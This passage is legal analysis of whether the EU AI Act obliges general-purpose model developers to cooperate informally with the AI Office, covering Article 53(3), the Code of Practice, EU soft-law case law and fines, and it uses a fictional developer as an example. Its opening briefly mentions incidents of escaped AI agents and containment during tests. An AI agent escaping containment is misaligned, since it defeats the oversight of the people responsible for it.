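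These four months were not typical, though. The security requests followed a summer of widely reported incidents, and it's hard to say how quickly the AI Office would have sent them without those incidents. But their subjects are fairly routine under the Code, and the copyright requests had nothing to do with escaped agents, so the Office had probably planned at least some of the requests beforehand. The Mythos talks are of little help here, because during most of them the Commission had no formal power to use instead.

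The AI Office also appears to have skipped the optional structured dialogue with OpenAI and Anthropic, if the Commission had in fact sent them only requests for information by December. The Commission could still hold one, even after opening proceedings, and a binding promise to contain agents during tests might be more useful to it than a fine.

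## Does the AI Act itself oblige developers to cooperate informally?

In March 2026, an official complained that large developers hesitated to share information, but the AI Office had no power at the time to make them share it. The developers may still have been breaking the law if an article of the AI Act requires the cooperation that the AI Office says it expects, since a duty can apply before anyone can enforce it.

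No article of the AI Act mentions informal cooperation with model developers, but several come fairly close. The table gives their key words as amended by the Omnibus, taken from Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

| Provision | Key words | Who has to act | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 53(3) | "shall cooperate as necessary" | Provider | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | "may rely on codes of practice", or else "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means" | Provider | 2 August 2025 |
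| Article 54(3)(d) | cooperate "upon a reasoned request" | EU representative of a provider outside the EU | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 56(5) | "shall aim to ensure" regular reports | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 89(1) | "may take the necessary actions to monitor" | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 96(1) | "shall develop guidelines" | Commission | 2 August 2026 |

Of these, the Omnibus changed only Article 96, and the topics it added there are unrelated to models. It also rewrote Article 56(6), which matters for the Code of Practice.

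Published legal commentary on Article 53(3) is hard to find, and no EU court appears to have interpreted any of these provisions. Any answer therefore rests on the wording and structure of the Act, and a court could disagree.

### The duty to cooperate "as necessary"

Under Article 53(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, providers "shall cooperate as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities in the exercise of their "competences and powers" under the Act. This duty is binding, but its scope is much less clear. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for breaching "the relevant provisions" of the Act, which presumably include this one, and Article 93 allows it to request that providers take measures to comply with Article 53.

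The wording of the duty to cooperate partly supports the view that it covers informal talks. Legislators wrote "competences" as well as "powers", and the Commission's competence to supervise providers is wider than its formal powers to demand information, test models and order measures. Supervision includes monitoring, and a technical compliance dialogue is a way of monitoring. If the AI Office can't understand a company's safety tests without talking to the people who run them, the company's cooperation is arguably "necessary".

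A narrow reading would also make Article 53(3) largely redundant, and courts are reluctant to read a provision that way. Articles 91 and 92 already require providers to answer requests for information and give access to their models, and Article 101 already penalises those that refuse.

The main argument against reading Article 53(3) as a duty to cooperate informally is that the AI Office could then demand information over the phone without meeting the conditions Article 91 sets for a formal request, such as stating its legal basis and purpose. Those conditions would protect nobody. The Office could also demand things that Articles 91 to 93 don't provide for, such as interviews with engineers.

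Recital 33 of the Omnibus addresses a similar problem in the AI Office's supervision of AI systems. Where the law sets out one of the Office's powers in detail, the Office "may not circumvent" the conditions and limits by relying on a related general power (Council of the European Union, *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading*, 2026). The recital is only an analogy, because it doesn't cover models and Article 53(3) is a duty on providers rather than a power of the Office. Still, it would be odd if the Office had to respect such limits when it investigates a company's chatbot but could ignore them when it investigates the model the chatbot runs on.

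Article 79(2) supports the same reading. It requires companies to "cooperate as necessary" with a national authority that is evaluating a risky AI system, so the phrase there means helping with a procedure that has already begun. The same paragraph requires the authority to "fully cooperate" with bodies that protect fundamental rights, which suggests that "as necessary" is the weaker standard.

Legislators can also list what extensive cooperation involves when they want it, as they did in Article 25(2) but not in Article 53(3). Article 25(2) applies when someone turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one. The final text of the Omnibus, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), requires the original company to "closely cooperate" with the new provider and lists what this includes: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

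Article 53(3) probably requires practical help with the Commission's work under the Act, but doesn't replace Article 91 as a way of demanding information. A provider would have to name a contact, help officials find their way around its documents, fix technical problems with access and not obstruct an investigation. This reading gives Article 53(3) a purpose without letting the Commission use it to bypass the safeguards in Article 91.

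Article 54 supports this reading. It requires a provider outside the EU to empower its representative to cooperate with the AI Office, "upon a reasoned request", in "any action" the Office takes in relation to the model. "Any action" is broad enough to include monitoring, but the Office still has to make a request and give reasons. A developer in Paris needs no representative, but requiring much more cooperation from it than from a developer in Toronto would make little sense. Legislators may have left "upon a reasoned request" out of Article 53(3) on purpose, but omitting a phrase would be a strange way to set a different standard for EU companies.

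Quillmere, the fictional Toronto developer from the reporting calendar, has a model on the EU market. In September 2027, the AI Office emails to propose an informal call about Quillmere's cybersecurity tests, and Quillmere replies that it would prefer a formal request. It has probably not breached Article 53(3), because the call is not necessary when the AI Office can get the information under Article 91. Quillmere would be in a much weaker position if it had already received a request for access to its model and its staff ignored evaluators who couldn't log in.

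The Commission's conduct fits this reading. In August 2026, it sent formal requests to companies that had stayed out of the dialogues, and there are no public reports that it accused any of them of breaching Article 53(3). This is weak evidence because a clear request under Article 91 is easier to enforce than a vague duty to cooperate, however the Commission interprets Article 53(3).

Even if read broadly, Article 53(3) would not require providers to report proactively, because it only obliges them to cooperate with the Commission in something the Commission is already doing.

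### Reporting by Code participants

Under Article 56(5), the AI Office "shall aim to ensure" that participants in a code of practice report to it regularly on how they have implemented their commitments and with what results.

The best argument for a duty on developers is that the AI Office can't ensure reporting unless someone is required to report. A company that joins a code of practice knows that the Act calls for regular reports from participants, so by joining it arguably accepts an obligation to report.

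Article 56(5) applies to the AI Office rather than developers, and only requires the Office to try. Where the Act requires developers to volunteer information, the wording is explicit: they "shall notify" the Commission of a systemic-risk model and "shall" report serious incidents. Article 56(5) also refers to "reporting commitments", which suggests promises rather than legal duties. The case against a duty on developers is much stronger here than under Article 53(3).

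Article 56(5) still gives the AI Office a firm basis for seeking reports from signatories. The Safety and Security Framework and the Model Report fit its description of those reports fairly well. The provision doesn't cover companies outside the Code, and it concerns how participants carry out their commitments, not everything the AI Office might want to know.

#### The Omnibus and Article 56(6)

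Until July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act didn't define this phrase, but it could have meant that an approved code would apply to companies that had not signed it. The Code's reporting commitments could then have become general duties. Article 56(6) in the Council of the European Union's text no longer contains this power. Paragraph 99 of the European Commission's guidelines still mentions it and is out of date.

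Under Article 56(9), the Commission can also adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds that a code is not adequate. These rules would bind every provider and could, for instance, set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But the Commission has assessed the current Code as adequate, so it would first have to reverse that assessment. Common rules also probably could not require something like a Model Report before release, because they can only implement duties that Articles 53 and 55 already contain.

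### What signing the Code changes

The argument that signing a code of practice creates an enforceable obligation starts from the word "commitment". Article 89(1) allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers adhere to codes, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in codes into account when it sets a fine. These rules might seem to make a signatory's commitments binding.

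Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers "may rely" on a code to demonstrate compliance, which suggests that a code is a way of proving that a company has met its duties, not a source of new ones. Article 101 does not list breaking a Code commitment among the grounds for a fine. Under Article 93(3), commitments that a provider offers in a structured dialogue become binding only if the Commission adopts a decision making them so, which would be unnecessary if a promise were enough.

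Signing the Code does not in itself create an obligation that the Commission can enforce, but breaking the Code can have legal consequences. Providers that "do not adhere" to an approved code must demonstrate compliance in another way, and a signatory that no longer keeps its commitments arguably does not adhere.

Suppose Quillmere stops sending Model Reports but doesn't withdraw its signature. The Commission could not fine it for the missing reports as such. But it could say that Quillmere no longer adheres to the safety chapter and has to show in some other way that it assesses and limits systemic risks. If Quillmere couldn't do so, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55.

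#### Companies outside the Code

The same provisions are the closest the Act comes to requiring companies outside the Code to explain their compliance without being asked. A company that "shall demonstrate" its means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission" presumably has to submit something to the Commission. This supports the demand for reports in paragraph 95 of the guidelines.

One could also read the sentence as a rule about the burden of proof. On this reading, if the Commission investigates, the company has to show that it complies, and the Commission doesn't have to show that it doesn't. The lack of a deadline favours this reading, since the Act does say how quickly providers must send notifications and incident reports. Either way, a company can't refuse to explain its measures once the Commission formally asks. But the Commission would find it much harder to fine a company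 for not volunteering an explanation, because the Act sets no deadline for one.

A company that has not signed the Code may have a stronger statutory duty to explain how it complies than a signatory does. Signatories send far more detailed reports, but they do most of this reporting under a commitment they made voluntarily.

Signing a code of practice also has no effect on the duty to cooperate. Under Article 53(4), providers can use a code to demonstrate compliance with Article 53(1), which covers documentation, copyright and the training summary. The duty to cooperate is in Article 53(3), so a signatory that sends every report on time could still breach that duty by obstructing an evaluation.

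#### The leftover word "approved"

The Omnibus removed the power to approve codes but left the phrase "approved code of practice" in Articles 53(4), 55(2) and 89(1). On a very literal reading, no code can now be approved, so every provider would have to show alternative means of compliance and the AI Office would have no code to monitor. Recital 41 of the Omnibus makes clear that this was not intended, since it says providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate.

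The recital refers to Article 54(2), which concerns EU representatives, but the intended reference must be Article 55(2). A court would almost certainly treat "approved" as "assessed as adequate", but a company could use the wording to argue against the Code's legal role.

### Monitoring and guidelines

Since August 2026, Article 89(1) has allowed the AI Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act. A public authority needs a legal basis for what it does, and this article provides one for technical compliance dialogues by expressly authorising the Office to ask questions, hold meetings and read what companies send it.

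Article 89(1) does not oblige a company to answer the AI Office's informal questions. One can argue that it does when combined with Article 53(3), because providers must cooperate when the Commission exercises its competences, and monitoring is one of them. But the articles that follow set out the steps a provider must submit to, including requests for information and evaluations. Legislators would hardly have needed to write those articles if every "necessary action" under Article 89(1) already bound the provider.

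Article 96 is even further from creating a duty to cooperate. It requires the Commission to develop guidelines on the "practical implementation" of the Act and lists topics for them, none of which concerns general-purpose models. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Commission could reasonably cite Article 96 as the basis for its 2025 guidelines. The article did not apply until a year after the guidelines came out, but this hardly matters, since the Commission doesn't need special permission to explain how it interprets a law.

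Paragraph 102 of the guidelines doesn't read as a definition of the cooperation required by the vague phrase "as necessary" in Article 53(3), though someone looking for a duty in the guidelines would probably argue that it is one. The European Commission cites no article for informal cooperation in that paragraph, while in paragraph 103 it cites Article 55 for the duty to report serious incidents. "Encourages" would also be a strange verb for a legal obligation.

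Article 99 of the Act requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they set penalties for breaches involving AI systems. It also lists a company's cooperation with the authorities, and whether it reported its own breach, among the factors that can affect a fine. Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, mentions none of these. The Commission may still consider cooperation and self-reporting when it judges whether a fine is proportionate, but the Act does not promise model developers anything in return.

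### Before August 2026

Under Article 113, Articles 88 to 94 began to apply a year after the duty to cooperate. The delay covered the Commission's exclusive competence to supervise providers (Article 88) and the AI Office's monitoring role (Article 89), as well as the formal powers.

For a year, then, providers had to cooperate with the Commission as it exercised its "competences and powers", although it did not yet have most of them. It could already designate systemic-risk models, for example, and the AI Office could request the technical documentation that Article 53(1) requires providers to keep. A company that had submitted a notification probably had to help the Commission understand it.

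A developer that turned down a technical compliance dialogue in November 2025 probably broke no rule, because Article 53(3) covers only competences "pursuant to this Regulation". The Commission's best argument for a wider duty is that the EU treaties give it a general task of overseeing how EU law is applied, which doesn't depend on the AI Act's timetable. But that task comes from the treaties, so Article 53(3) probably doesn't cover it.

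A company that refused a request for its technical documentation during that year is in a different position, because that duty already applied. In paragraph 115 of its guidelines, the Commission says that from 2 August 2026 it will enforce the rules against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". If the company was still withholding the documents on that date, the Commission could fine it. If it had handed them over before then, a fine would be hard to justify, because Article 101 did not apply during the breach.

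Under Article 111(3), providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation". Read literally, those obligations include the duty to cooperate. They might even include the duty to answer a request for information, in which case the Commission would have a power that these companies could ignore for a year. It seems unlikely that legislators intended this, and they probably had in mind duties that take time to prepare for, such as documentation. A company whose only models date from before August 2025 could still argue that the duty to cooperate does not yet apply to it.

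### During training

Of these expectations, informal cooperation during training has the least support in the Act. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude research and development before release, which is an obstacle here as it is for incident reports. Article 3(3) is another obstacle, because a company becomes the provider of a model only when it places the model on the market. The Council of the European Union's text shows that the Omnibus changed none of these provisions.

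Article 2(6) adds an exclusion for models made solely for scientific research, but this rarely helps a commercial developer.

The arguments for a duty to report incidents before release, based on the model's lifecycle and on Article 52, apply here too. Article 52 also uses the word "provider" for a company that may have to notify the Commission before training has started, so perhaps legislators used the word the same way in Article 53(3).

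The two sides can be reconciled, at least for safety assessments. Article 55 may not regulate training as it happens, but a company that releases a systemic-risk model must have assessed its risks properly by then. If that requires tests during training, a company that didn't run them will be in breach on the day of release. This reasoning works less well for cooperation. A company can show its test results afterwards, but it can't go back and have the conversations with the AI Office that it didn't have during training. If Article 53(3) didn't apply at that stage, releasing the model doesn't make the earlier lack of cooperation a breach.

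How strong the duty is also depends on what the company already has on the market:

| What the company is training | Duty to cooperate during training? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its first general-purpose model | Almost certainly not, apart from matters connected with a notification | The company is not yet a provider in the ordinary sense |
| An entirely new model, when it already sells others | Probably not | It is a provider, but Article 2(8) excludes the development work |
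| A new version of a model it has released | Yes, within the limits of Article 53(3) | The Commission treats both versions as one model, which is already on the market |

The entry for new versions depends on the Commission's broad understanding of "model", which appears in the guidelines and does not bind a court.

The most direct evidence of what legislators wanted from developers during training is recital 112, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces alongside the articles. The recital explains why early notification is valuable and adds that "providers can start to engage with the AI Office early on". "Can" describes an opportunity, and the sentence would make little sense if Article 53(3) already required developers to engage during training. The recital also says that early information is especially important for models that a company plans to release as open-source, because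 the necessary measures may be harder to take after release. That is a good practical reason to talk early, but the only duty legislators created from it was a duty to notify.

The Act explicitly provides for early cooperation in its rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments where a company can develop and test an AI system before release. Under Article 57, the authority gives participants guidance on "regulatory expectations" and, on request, written proof of what they have done. If participants follow the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine them for breaches of the Act. Joining is voluntary. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to run a sandbox, but only for AI systems under its supervision. The Act gives no comparable protection to a developer that talks to the AI Office while training a model, which makes it less likely that legislators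 meant to make such talks compulsory without saying so.

### The three expectations in paragraph 102

The AI Act does not oblige a company training an entirely new model to cooperate informally during training. The company must notify the Commission if the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and should probably answer questions about that notification, but it can decline everything else. Once a model is on the market, Article 53(3) requires the provider to give practical help with the Commission's work, but the provider can probably insist that questions come as a request under Article 91. The word "encourages" in the Commission's guidelines is therefore accurate, while "expected" on its web page suggests more than the Act supports.

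The AI Act requires developers to report proactively only where a specific article says so, not whenever the AI Office might find information useful. Article 52 requires notifications, and Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents. A developer that has not signed the Code must also demonstrate how it complies, but it is unclear whether it must do so before the Commission asks. Signatories send their Frameworks and Model Reports because they committed to do so under the Code. Article 56(5) gives the AI Office a reason to seek these documents but no right to receive them.

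Providers are already largely obliged to collaborate in formal proceedings. They must comply when the European Commission uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93, and Article 53(3) also requires them to give practical help. The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings, so the duty to comply can start before then too.

"Actively engage" still goes further than the law requires. A provider can presumably decline a structured dialogue, and doesn't have to offer commitments in one. Under the implementing regulation, a provider "may" respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine, so it can stay silent. If it responds, its answer must be correct, complete and not misleading.

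## What legal effect can a non-binding expectation have?

When the AI Act doesn't require something the AI Office expects, the only basis for that expectation is the guidelines, a web page or an FAQ. Lawyers call such texts soft law because they aren't binding but can still have legal or practical effects. No EU court appears to have ruled on the AI Office's expectations, but the courts have ruled for decades on the effects of recommendations, notices and guidelines in other fields. Those judgments suggest that the guidelines restrict the Commission more than they restrict developers.

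### How EU courts treat soft law

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), quoted by the Court of Justice in *Belgium v Commission* (2018), lists five kinds of legal act. Regulations, directives and decisions are binding in different ways, while recommendations and opinions "shall have no binding force". Guidelines are not on the list, so courts have to decide from their content and context whether they are binding.

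The Court of Justice's 1989 judgment in *Case C-322/88*, usually called *Grimaldi*, is the oldest of the main judgments on soft law. A Brussels labour tribunal hearing Salvatore Grimaldi's dispute with Belgium's fund for occupational diseases asked the Court what effect recommendations had. The Court answered that they create no rights on which a person can rely in a national court, but that national judges must take them into consideration, especially when the recommendations supplement binding EU law.

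Suppose a company that builds products on someone else's model sues that model's developer over missing documentation, and the two disagree about whether the model is general-purpose. A national judge would have to consider the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP but could reach a different conclusion. Paragraph 102 would be much less useful to a judge, because it doesn't interpret any article of the Act.

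The Court of Justice's *Dansk Rørindustri and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2005) concerned a cartel of district heating pipe manufacturers. The Commission had calculated their fines using guidelines it adopted only after the infringements. The Court rejected the companies' objections to this, but held that the Commission had limited its own discretion by publishing the guidelines. If it departed from them in an individual case, it risked breaching general principles such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations.

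The same reasoning could help AI developers. Under the guidelines, the threshold for becoming a provider by modifying a model is a third of the original training compute. If the Commission fined a company as a provider for a modification that used a fifth, the company would have a strong argument against the fine, although the guidelines also allow for case-by-case assessment. But the "collaborative" approach that the Commission promises in paragraph 102 is probably too vague to stop the AI Office from sending a formal request before trying dialogue.

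Guidelines don't limit other authorities in this way. JD Supra recounts that the French competition authority imposed a €5 million fine over an agreement between Expedia and the railway company SNCF to create an online travel agency. Expedia argued that the companies' market shares were below the thresholds in a Commission notice on minor agreements. In *Expedia Inc. v. Autorité de la concurrence and Others* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a national authority may apply the EU ban on anti-competitive agreements even below those thresholds. The notice limited only the Commission's discretion. A commentary in Competition Policy International concludes that national authorities are completely free to decide whether to consider the thresholds.

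This matters less for the rules on models, because only the Commission enforces them. But after a developer settles a question with the AI Office, other authorities could still raise it under other EU laws, which the Commission's guidelines don't cover. For example, a national data protection authority could object to the developer's training data.

#### When a court can review soft law

In *Belgium v Commission*, Belgium argued that a Commission recommendation on protecting consumers and minors from the risks of online gambling was a hidden directive, and asked the courts to annul it. The Court of Justice refused to consider annulment because the Treaty gives the Commission a power "to exhort and to persuade" that is separate from its power to bind. It made an exception for texts that are recommendations in name only.

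Belgium had pointed out that the German and Dutch versions used more mandatory language. The Court replied that the wording of some language versions could not override the others, and that the text as a whole was mostly non-mandatory. A developer would need more than the word "expects" to show that paragraph 102 is binding.

The Court of Justice extended this approach to guidelines in *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021). The European Banking Authority had published guidelines on how banks should design and sell retail products, and the French supervisor announced that it would follow them. A French banking federation challenged that announcement in a national court. The Court of Justice found the guidelines valid. It also held that nobody could bring an action to annul them, but that a national court could ask it whether they were valid.

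The banking guidelines were closer to binding than the Commission's guidelines on models. By law, banks and supervisors had to "make every effort" to comply with them, and supervisors that didn't comply had to explain why. The AI Act contains no such duty for model providers. If the banking guidelines were not binding, it's hard to see how paragraph 102 could be.

In the banking case, the Court also checked strictly whether the European Banking Authority had stayed within its powers when it issued guidelines, because legislators had defined those powers precisely. A developer could similarly argue that the Commission exceeded its task of explaining the Act by adding its own expectations. But the Treaty gives the Commission a general power to make recommendations, so this argument would probably fail as long as the expectations remain voluntary.

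### Whether the Commission can fine a developer for declining to talk

The European Commission almost certainly can't fine a developer just for declining informal talks. Article 101, as the Commission reproduces it, lists four grounds for a fine, and only a breach of "the relevant provisions" of the Act could apply here. The Commission would therefore need an article that makes the talks compulsory. The only serious candidate is Article 53(3), which requires developers to cooperate "as necessary" but probably doesn't make informal talks compulsory.

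The general rules on penalties make it difficult to interpret that duty broadly. In the pipe cartel case, the Court of Justice recognised that the ban on retroactive criminal laws also applies to fines for breaching EU competition rules. It drew on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires the law to define offences and penalties. Courts may clarify a vague rule over time, but they may not punish a company under a new interpretation it could not reasonably have foreseen. An EU court would very likely apply the same principle to fines of up to 3 percent of turnover under the AI Act.

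The Court also recalled that a directive cannot create or increase anyone's criminal liability until a law implements it. Since directives at least bind the member states, a text that binds no provider is an even weaker basis for punishment.

The Commission's best reply would rely on the same judgment. The Court treated the fining guidelines as "law" when it examined whether the companies could have foreseen their fines, and said that professional businesses can be expected to take legal advice. The Commission might therefore argue that paragraph 102 gave developers fair warning of what "as necessary" means.

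This argument has two problems. First, the fines in the pipe cartel case were based on a regulation, and the guidelines only explained how the Commission would calculate them. Second, a lawyer who read that the AI Office "encourages" cooperation during training would tell the developer that cooperation was optional. The word "expected" on the web page is a slightly better warning, but the web page is a weaker document.

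The Commission could rewrite paragraph 102 to say that refusing informal talks breaches Article 53(3). Developers would then know its position and would find it harder to call a later fine unforeseeable. They could still argue that the Commission had misread the article, and a court would not have to accept the Commission's interpretation.

#### Refusal as evidence of something else

Refusing to talk could still hurt a developer in a case about another breach. Quillmere, the fictional Toronto company, declined a call about its cybersecurity tests in September 2027. If the Commission later found its security inadequate under Article 55, the fine would be for the poor security, but the Commission would have to prove intent or negligence. It could argue that Quillmere was negligent because it passed up a chance to learn about the problem.

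That would be fair evidence if the AI Office had named the weakness in its invitation, but poor evidence if it had only proposed a general conversation, because Quillmere would then have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

A developer that does talk takes a different risk, a possible fine for giving wrong information. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 "or" for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The more natural reading is that both halves concern requests under Article 91, and the principle that the law must define offences clearly supports this. But the sentence could have been drafted better. Read literally, the second half could also cover a wrong answer in an informal call, and a developer would then be safer saying nothing.

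### Relying on the AI Office's assurances

EU law protects legitimate expectations, so a company that has relied on an authority's promise can sometimes hold the authority to it. To meet the demanding test, the company needs "precise, unconditional and consistent information from authorised and reliable sources", according to *Legitimate expectations*, a summary by the legal research project Nordic Procurement Enforcement. The information can take any form, so in principle an email or even a remark in a meeting could qualify.

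The pipe cartel case shows how narrowly the courts interpret such promises. Some companies had cooperated with the Commission hoping for lower fines. The Court of Justice accepted that they could rely on the published Leniency Notice, which offered companies that disclosed cartels reductions of certain percentages. The Commission had even written in it that the notice would create legitimate expectations. But the companies could not rely on a draft of the notice, on the reductions that others had received before, or on the Commission continuing to calculate fines in the same way.

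The companies in the pipe cartel case cited an older case in which the Court had found that a fine violated a company's legitimate expectations. For two years, the Commission had tolerated deliveries above that company's quota, and then fined it without warning it individually that this tolerance had ended. In the pipe cartel case, the Court refused to apply that ruling to competition law, where the Commission needs to be able to change its policy.

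It is uncertain which approach a court would follow under the AI Act. The Act resembles competition law in its fines and in the Commission's broad discretion. But if the AI Office knew about a specific shortcoming for two years, discussed it regularly and never objected, the developer's position would look much like that of the company with the quota.

The strength of an assurance from the AI Office therefore depends heavily on what it contains:

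- **The published assurance for the first year.** The assurance that the AI Office would not hold slow implementation against signatories is reasonably precise and comes from an official source. It covers only companies that adhered to the Code, and in its general FAQ the European Commission announced full enforcement from 2 August 2026 in the same answer, so it gives no protection for delays after that date.
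- **The promise about fines.** Unlike the Leniency Notice, the European Commission's guidelines contain no percentages for companies that follow the Code, so a signatory can't expect any particular reduction.
- **A favourable comment in a dialogue.** If an official tells Quillmere that its evaluation plan "looks sensible", Quillmere has a friendly opinion. If the AI Office writes that a specified plan satisfies a specified measure of the Code and that it will take no action on that point, Quillmere has a much better case.
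- **Silence.** A developer that sends a report and hears nothing has received no assurance, unless perhaps the silence lasts for years and the AI Office clearly knew about the problem.

Even a precise written assurance gives a developer limited protection. The Commission makes the formal decisions, so it could argue that technical staff had no authority to promise that it wouldn't act. EU courts also generally refuse to protect expectations that conflict with clear legal rules. For example, an official can't exempt a developer from having to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model within two weeks. An assurance is more valuable where the Act is vague, as it is about what counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation.

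An assurance that fails this test may still help a developer that followed the AI Office's written advice. The developer could argue that it was not negligent, and there can be no fine without intent or negligence. Supporting this argument is probably the most useful legal effect of a good record of the dialogues, and a reason to confirm important points in writing.

### Challenging an expectation or a warning

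A developer might want a court to review an expectation before deciding whether to comply. The leading case on this is the Court of Justice's *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981). In December 1980, the Commission opened competition proceedings against IBM and sent it a statement of objections, which formally sets out the alleged infringements. IBM asked the Court to annul both steps.

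The Court refused to hear the case at that stage. A company can challenge an act only if it has binding legal effects and distinctly changes the company's legal position. The two steps only prepared a later decision, and IBM could raise any defects in them when challenging that decision. The Court accepted that the statement might show IBM that it faced a real risk of a fine, but called this "merely a consequence of fact".

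An informal warning from the AI Office is weaker than the document IBM received, so a developer would have very little chance of getting it annulled. That would probably be true even if the warning restarted the five-year period for imposing a fine. When IBM made a similar argument about time limits, the Court treated the interruption as an ordinary effect of a procedural step.

Later judgments by the lower EU court, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), support the same conclusion. In *Case T-9/97* (1997), the court held that documents Commission officials draw up during an investigation are preparatory. In *Case T-95/99*, it took the same view of comments that the Commission had left open to further observations. An AI Office email that criticises a risk assessment and asks for the developer's view would fit that description well.

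This is true even when the opinion comes from a senior official. In *Vereniging Prodifarma e.a. v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), the Court of First Instance held that companies could not challenge a letter in which a member of the Commission gave a member state an opinion on whether an agreement was lawful.

A court can review an informal statement if it settles a legal question. The Court of First Instance's *Compagnie Nationale Air France v Commission of the European Communities* (1994) concerned a spokesman's statement that a merger fell outside the EU's merger rules. Air France, a competitor, was allowed to challenge the statement because it determined that the Commission would not examine the merger under those rules. When Thomas Regnier told AI developers in September 2026 to get their house in order, he did not settle a legal question. If a spokesperson announced that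 a named model was not a systemic-risk model, a competitor could try to use the Air France ruling to challenge that announcement.

The IBM judgment also mentions a type of letter that companies could challenge because it changed their legal position. Under the competition rules of the time, a company that notified the Commission of an agreement was protected from fines until the Commission sent it such a letter. The nearest equivalent under the AI Act might be a letter telling a signatory that the AI Office no longer regards it as adhering to the Code. The company would then have to demonstrate compliance in another way. A court would probably reject the comparison, though, because the Code never protected the company from fines and the letter might only express the Office's opinion.

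#### Getting a demand before a court

A developer that objects to an informal question can decline to answer and wait for a formal request under Article 91. Because that request is binding, it is probably a reviewable act. The developer could ask the General Court to annul it, but would normally have to answer in the meantime unless the court suspended the request.

A provider can also wait for a fine and object to the guidelines when it challenges the fine, as the pipe companies did. This route is more realistic than the one the French banks used, because the Commission deals with model providers directly rather than through a national authority. A national court could still refer a question about the guidelines to the Court of Justice, but only in a genuine dispute in which their validity mattered.

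These routes all depend on a refusal or a formal decision. A developer that complies with an expectation it dislikes will rarely get a judgment on whether it had to comply, so the AI Office's expectations could shape the industry's behaviour for years without a court examining them.

### Effects on requests and fines

Non-binding expectations can affect developers indirectly, mainly through the number of formal requests they receive and the size of a possible fine. The extra requests that companies outside the Code may receive are lawful as long as each one meets the Act's conditions. If the AI Office sent unnecessary requests to make refusal burdensome, a developer could argue that the requests were disproportionate or that the Office was misusing its power, but the developer would need evidence of that motive.

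The factors that affect a fine differ between AI systems, under Article 99(7), and models, under Article 101.

| Factor | Article 99(7), AI systems | Article 101, models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature, gravity and duration of the breach | Listed | Listed |
| Intent or negligence | Affects the fine | Required for any fine |
| Cooperation with authorities to remedy the breach and limit its effects | Listed | Not mentioned |
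| Whether the company reported the breach itself | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Action to reduce the harm to those affected | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Commitments under a code of practice | Not mentioned | Listed |
| Binding commitments under Article 93 | Not mentioned | Listed |

The contrast is striking because the AI Office relies heavily on cooperation and reporting by model developers. But even Article 99(7) only covers cooperation in putting a breach right, so regular contact during training would not clearly count.

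The Commission can probably reduce a model provider's fine for cooperation, though it doesn't have to. Article 101 doesn't mention cooperation, but the history of competition law suggests that legislators didn't deliberately exclude it. The regulation in the pipe cartel case listed only the gravity and duration of an infringement as factors for setting fines, yet the Commission reduced fines for cooperation under its Leniency Notice. The Court of Justice said that no exhaustive list of factors determines gravity, and that each company's conduct can matter.

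For signatories of the Code, the Act is firmer than the guidelines. In the guidelines, the Commission says that it "may" take implemented commitments into account. Article 101 of the Act requires it to consider commitments made in codes, but doesn't say that they must lead to a lower fine. A company that made commitments and ignored them might get no benefit, or might look worse than one that made none.

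Higher fines for companies that refuse informal cooperation would be harder to defend than discounts for those that cooperate, because the Commission would be punishing companies for something the law allows. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the Commission fines a cooperative company €30 million and an uncooperative one €40 million for the same breach. The first company received a discount if the normal fine is €40 million, but if it is €30 million, the second paid €10 million extra for refusing to cooperate. Neither company could tell which had happened, because the guidelines don't give a starting amount.

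### Whether pressure can make an expectation binding

An expectation might be formally voluntary and still leave a company with little real choice. In the gambling case, Advocate General Michal Bobek found many signs that the Commission intended its recommendation to have legal effects and induce compliance, according to CMS's *Court of Justice rejects call to annul Online Gambling Guidelines*. In the banking case, where he also advised the Court of Justice, he proposed asking whether the addressee could reasonably see a text as inducing compliance, or even effectively imposing it.

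Bobek's approach fits the AI Office's position rather well. The European Banking Authority issued its guidelines mainly for other supervisors to apply. The Commission, by contrast, writes the guidelines on models, supervises the companies that read them and decides their fines. A small developer may not want to risk declining an invitation from an authority with all three roles.

The Court didn't adopt Bobek's approach in either case. In the banking case, the Court of Justice acknowledged that the guidelines could lead supervisors to urge banks to change their practices significantly, and to consider whether a bank complied when they examined it, but it still found no binding effects. This ruling and the IBM judgment make it unlikely that a court would treat paragraph 102 as binding merely because developers feel pressure to follow it.

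The Court has good reasons for its approach. If every persuasive text were open to annulment, authorities might publish less about how they interpret the law, and companies would learn the Commission's views only when it investigated them. But the approach works best when a company can refuse to meet an expectation without serious consequences, and the consequences of refusing vary from one AI Office expectation to another.

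Developers seem to face modest pressure to take part in informal talks. A developer that declines may get a formal request, but the security requests of 2026 suggest that taking part doesn't always prevent this.

The pressure to report is stronger for a company outside the Code. If it doesn't produce the gap analysis the Commission suggests, the Commission might find its alternative means of compliance inadequate and fine it for breaching Article 53 or 55. A cautious company will probably write the gap analysis, even if its lawyers are confident that the law doesn't require one.

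## What can happen to information that a developer volunteers?

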